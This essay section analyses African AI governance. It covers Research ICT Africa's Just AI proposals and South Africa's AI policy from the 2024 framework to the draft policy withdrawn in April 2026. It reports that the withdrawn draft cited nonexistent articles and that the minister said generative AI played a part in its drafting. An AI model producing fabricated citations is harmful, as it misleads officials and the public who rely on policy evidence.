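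Yilma and Wodajo (2026) similarly conclude in *Strategy as governance* that all but a few African states have yet to turn their AI strategies into laws or other concrete measures. Their paper is an editorial introducing a set of journal articles, so it judges the continent broadly and is less useful for identifying which governments are furthest behind. The OECD comes to much the same view from a workshop with officials from 12 African countries in March 2026. It reports that governments struggle to keep projects going after the pilot stage, and that foreign aid is falling at a time when AI's benefits may take years to arrive.

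People at RIA increasingly see implementation as the difficulty too. In June 2026 its four Just AI fellows, who had studied the conference's findings, presented lessons for policymakers in southern Africa. RIA's *Governance beyond ethics* reports their view that the African Union's frameworks are a strong foundation, and that the challenge is to implement and enforce policy as well as to write it. One fellow, Emmanuel Kpakpo Brown, said they had asked which institutions had the "authority, expertise, and political capacity" to put justice into practice. Answering that means examining the ministries, regulators and courts that would have to act on the strategies, rather than the strategies themselves.

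### Does a justice test ask too much?

A government that cannot pay for its current plan might reasonably object to a longer one. Impact assessments, public participation and environmental measurement all take staff, and the few officials who understand AI may already be trying to carry out the strategy. In *Beyond fairness*, RIA accepts that justice is "a higher standard" and insists that it is the right one, but this does not help a ministry decide what to do first.

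RIA's more practical answer is to use existing law. Its *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) proposes that governments classify an algorithm's decisions as "administrative action" when it performs a public function, such as allocating welfare. Officials would then have to show that the decisions were lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair. If software stopped a woman's welfare grant, she could challenge the decision much as she would if a clerk had made it. As with strict liability, the country would need working courts but not a new regulator. The agency would also need someone who could explain the software.

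The same article also calls for citizen-led councils with the legal power to suspend harmful systems, and for compulsory impact assessments designed with communities. The objection applies much more strongly to these proposals. Parliament would have to establish the councils, and the treasury would have to pay people able to judge whether a system was dangerous. The OECD advises that where regulators are weak, enforcing existing law better may do more good than creating new institutions. Kimumwe, by contrast, wants countries to work towards specific AI laws, with clear mandates and guaranteed resources for the bodies that enforce them. The OECD's approach seems safer for a country short of money, since several African states already have a data protection law but no working authority to enforce it.

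The fellows want the law to require companies to keep records that let people trace a harmful decision to its cause and to whoever is liable. Courts and regulators would then have less to reconstruct after something went wrong, but companies would bear more of the cost. A small Kenyan start-up would find this harder to afford than a multinational would. Ndaka has a similar worry about the Kenyan bill.

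In August 2026 RIA applied the Framework to government and corporate purchasing. Dube (2026), in *Procurement as a justice failure*, argues that buyers exclude smaller African firms by bundling contracts and by requiring bidders to be large, have a long track record and complete extensive compliance paperwork. When multinationals keep winning, governments lose some of their ability to shape AI for local needs. For example, a health ministry might put data storage, appointment software and translation into one tender and require ten years' experience. If it offered the translation work separately and accepted a successful pilot as experience, a local company could bid.

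This kind of reform suits a government with little capacity, because such a government already buys software and can change the terms of its next tender. But the ministry would have to supervise several suppliers, and a young company is more likely to fail halfway through a contract. Dube counts risk-averse contracting among the barriers, but some caution makes sense when a ministry cannot afford to buy the same system twice.

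The objection is also weaker for governments that can carry out their plans. Egypt has developed Karnak, a large language model for Arabic, and the OECD reports that public bodies already use it to support services and process government documents. Because Egyptians already deal with a state that uses AI, Moyo and Chetty's concerns about human rights safeguards and participation matter more there than they would if the strategy had not been carried out.

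## South Africa's AI policy from the 2024 framework to the withdrawn 2026 draft

South Africa, where RIA is based, has spent more than two years on a national AI policy without adopting one. The communications department published a National AI Policy Framework in August 2024 and a full draft policy in April 2026. The minister withdrew the draft sixteen days later because its reference list included works that did not exist. RIA's researchers had criticised the framework early on, and Gillwald now sits on the panel advising on a new draft, so RIA's influence can be examined more closely here than in Kenya or Egypt.

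### The 2024 framework and RIA's critique

Officials built the framework on the Futures Triangle, a planning method that weighs present pressures, future goals and inherited obstacles such as inequality. The OECD counts twelve strategic pillars in the framework, while RIA's researchers counted nine.

In *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, three of those researchers, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), praised the framework's emphasis on evidence-based policymaking but doubted that it could guide the next steps. (Their article dates the framework to the third quarter of 2025, which must be a slip, since the article came out in November 2024.) The framework did not assign specific responsibilities or explain how different sectors would coordinate. Officials had proposed a platform of interested groups to guide implementation, but had not said who would sit on it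 or how it would make decisions. It was also unclear how a government with a strained budget would pay for new bodies. Timcke and colleagues thought it was not too early to debate different institutional models.

They wanted the government to connect the framework to its trade and competition policies, the National Development Plan and the African Union's AI strategy. Drawing on RIA's After Access surveys, they argued that wider internet coverage would not help people who could not afford to use it, and that connectivity should become a fundamental right. They complained that officials had not distinguished teaching pupils about AI from using AI to teach them, and had overlooked the risk that trained people would leave the country. They asked for investment targets for training, and for more attention to market concentration, workers' bargaining power and trade agreements that would secure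 access to hardware, which is controlled mostly by American, European and Chinese companies.

The list is long, given their worry about strained budgets, and they do not rank its items. The government could also fairly reply that a first step need not decide every institution's membership. The draft policy would have to decide more of these details, so it is a better test of whether the government had an answer.

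### The draft policy of April 2026

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The draft had six pillars: skills, inclusive growth and jobs, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, culture and international integration, and human-centred deployment. The idea of stricter rules for systems that could do more harm came from the European Union's AI Act. An organisation using AI in a high-risk setting, such as credit scoring, would have to explain the system's outputs well enough for people to challenge them, and a named person would have to be accountable.

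Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields. The Information Regulator would oversee personal data, the Competition Commission would oversee digital markets, and the financial regulators would oversee AI in finance. ICASA, which replaced the two communications regulators where Gillwald worked in the 1990s, would cover networks and broadcasting. The department would run a forum to coordinate the regulators.

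The department also proposed seven new bodies. A National AI Commission would coordinate the policy, and an AI Regulatory Authority would audit and certify systems. People could challenge automated decisions through an AI ombudsperson, and an insurance "superfund" would compensate them when liability was hard to establish. The other three were an ethics board, a safety institute and an AI-powered centre for monitoring public services.

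The superfund was modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which is funded by a fuel levy. AI has no obvious equivalent of fuel sales on which to charge a levy. In *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper asks who would finance the superfund and presumes it would be the taxpayer.

Under the timetable, the government would finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year. In 2026/27 it would bring in rules for high-risk AI, adopt strategies for each sector, and start designing the new institutions and securing money for them. The rest would follow in 2027/28.

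South Africa's financial year ends on 31 March, so the first year was over before the draft appeared. The second year's problem was more serious, because rules for high-risk systems would take effect while the department was still designing the authority meant to enforce them. Existing regulators might have enforced the rules in the meantime, but they would have needed money too, and the draft's section on resources lists training, data centres and research grants but gives no amount for any of them. After the department briefed parliament in February, Baker McKenzie wrote in *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) that it expected the sector strategies to follow only from 2027/28, which is a year later than in the draft and probably more realistic.

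### What RIA's researchers had asked for and what they got

The draft went a long way towards assigning responsibilities as Timcke and colleagues wanted, giving roles to seven existing organisations and to each of the new bodies. But many of these roles overlapped. If a bank's software rejected a woman's loan application and she suspected bias, the Information Regulator could examine how the bank used her data, the financial regulators could examine the bank's use of AI, and the Human Rights Commission could look for discrimination. The AI Regulatory Authority would audit the software for fairness, and the ombudsperson would hear her challenge. The coordinating forum could have divided up this work, but its listed members did not include the Human Rights Commission, the new authority or the ombudsperson.

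The department was vaguer about representation. The National AI Commission would take input from government, industry and civil society, but the department had not even decided whether it would be a public entity or a more independent non-profit company with some public funding.

The closest match was on internet access. The department suggested declaring universal access a socio-economic right, much as Timcke and colleagues had proposed, and monitoring the price of cheap devices. Such a right might take a long time to help anyone. South Africa's constitution requires the state to provide access to housing and health care only progressively and within its available resources, and a right to the internet would probably come with the same limits.

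The draft also included international exchanges and programmes to bring back knowledge from South Africans abroad, to address the loss of skilled people, but it set no investment targets for training. On hardware, the department recommended partnerships with foreign cloud companies. It also recorded "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure endangers sensitive data, and called for plans to depend less on American and Chinese hardware. A country can do some of both, but the department did not say which should come first when money is short. Its main answer to job losses was retraining, which does little for the bargaining power of people who keep their jobs.

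The biggest gap was still funding. Timcke and colleagues had asked how the government would pay for new structures. Almost a year and a half later, the department proposed seven of them but put off saying how it would pay for them. Kenya has not funded its strategy either, but it at least published a total cost.

Even the points that match are weak evidence of RIA's influence, because the department received 32 submissions on the framework and many people worry about data prices and emigration. RIA's 2024 economic policy brief made a more distinctive proposal, strict liability for companies that provide AI, but the department chose a different approach. DLA Piper lists strict liability among the questions the draft left open. The superfund would have moved some of the cost from companies to whoever financed it. The draft does mention "a just AI approach" to regulation, which is RIA's term,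 but only in a list of options to consider later.

### The withdrawal and the redraft

The news site News24 found that the draft cited articles that did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were false, according to TechCentral, and editors of three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles credited to them. DLA Piper says that at least 10 per cent of the academic sources were false.

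Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announced the withdrawal on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" because it had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He later told parliament that generative AI had played a part in the drafting and that its use had been irresponsible. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that the official notice was dated 12 June. The deadline for public comments had passed two days earlier.

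The draft had passed an impact assessment and received clearance from the heads of other government departments and from Cabinet. Baker McKenzie thought the first two clearances suggested broad support within government. That may well be right, but evidently nobody looked up the references during these reviews. One official could have checked all 67 in a few days, so this failure of capacity had little to do with money.

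Malatsi told MPs that there had been little dispute over much of the draft's substance until the exposé. This was only mildly reassuring, because the draft had been out for just two weeks. The technology investor Stafford Masie had objected, warning that the government was putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure and could regulate South Africa out of the global AI economy. The false references make it hard to know which proposals rested on anything the drafters had read, though they do not make the proposals wrong. Timcke and colleagues had praised the framework for its evidence-based policymaking.

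In May, Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the policy. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel, and Gillwald is a member. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* that the panel advises the minister while a team in the department redrafts the policy. The experts assess the withdrawn draft's positions and evidence, and recommend what to revise, expand or remove. At the end, they give an opinion on whether the new draft reflects their advice.

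The experts also have to recommend real sources to replace the false ones. This could go badly if the department looks for papers that support what it already wanted to do. The experts' power to recommend removing a policy position therefore matters more than their help with the references.

The schedule has slipped. In May the department planned to take the new draft to Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, a target also given in Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). By September Malatsi was promising only that the draft would reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026), with public comment to follow (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). If Cabinet approves the draft in late March and the public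 again gets sixty days to comment, the government cannot finish before about June 2027.

In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them on the new text, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The redraft was still under way on 4 December, when Rosman discussed it in a TechCentral interview, *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026).

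### Does South Africa need a separate AI policy?

The delay does less damage if existing regulators can already handle much of AI regulation. Plantinga and colleagues, writing on policy learning in Africa, argue that new AI policies overlook regulatory capabilities that states already have. South Africa has more of these than most countries on the continent. Its data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated profiling, including profiling of a person's creditworthiness. The woman the bank's software turned down could use that law today. DLA Piper also wants the government to use existing law and institutions where possible, and gives data protection as the example.

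This criticism applies only partly to the withdrawn draft. The department identified the existing regulators and gave them work. But it proposed a new authority to audit systems and a new ombudsperson to hear complaints, without showing that the existing bodies could not do these jobs with more staff. The new bodies would also take time to set up.

The department admits that oversight bodies often struggle to keep up with AI, and existing regulators' capabilities vary by sector. Finance and communications have specialised regulators with long experience of supervising companies, while education and agriculture, two of the draft's three priority sectors, probably have less regulatory capacity to build on.

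On balance, Plantinga and colleagues' argument weakens the case for seven new bodies but strengthens the case for a short policy. Someone still has to decide which regulator takes which complaint, find the gaps between regulators and pay for people who understand the technology, and no single regulator can do that for the others.

The government seemed to move in this direction in July, when it decided to issue guidelines and leave sectors to write their own AI strategies, according to *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026). The withdrawn draft had also planned sector strategies, so how radical the change is depends on what happens to the seven bodies. The parliamentary committee has been considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An act could give regulators powers that a policy cannot, but it would take time to pass and would not supply the staff.

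### How much influence has RIA had?

Gillwald's seat on the panel is RIA's most direct route into the policy. The appointment was personal, since Malatsi picked the members and contacted them directly, according to MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*. Gillwald had worked on communications policy for three decades, and he may have chosen her more for that record than for RIA's AI4D-funded work. Six other people also advise the minister, who doesn't have to follow any of the advice. If the government publishes the panel's final opinion with the new draft, outsiders could see which recommendations the department followed, but perhaps not who made them.

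The effect of Gillwald's advice to the government during its G20 presidency in 2025 is even harder to isolate. Governments negotiate G20 texts among themselves, and the texts are not binding. An adviser may improve the host's position on AI without changing the final wording, and if a phrase the adviser favoured does appear, several other delegations may have wanted it too.

The British government's review of AI4D credits grantees across the programme with contributing to more than ten policies. This is reasonable evidence that the programme's researchers could get governments to listen, but weak evidence about RIA, which was one grantee among many. "Contributing" could mean writing a chapter or attending a consultation, and the count does not show what a government would have done without the help. Britain also funds the programme, so it has some interest in a good result.

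Counting policies also gives equal weight to very different outcomes. Kenya's strategy would count even though it has no dedicated budget, and so might a South African draft that was withdrawn after sixteen days. RIA has better evidence of influence from its earlier work on mobile charges in Namibia. That account also came from a funder, but it names the research, the regulator that used it and the charge that fell, so others could check it.
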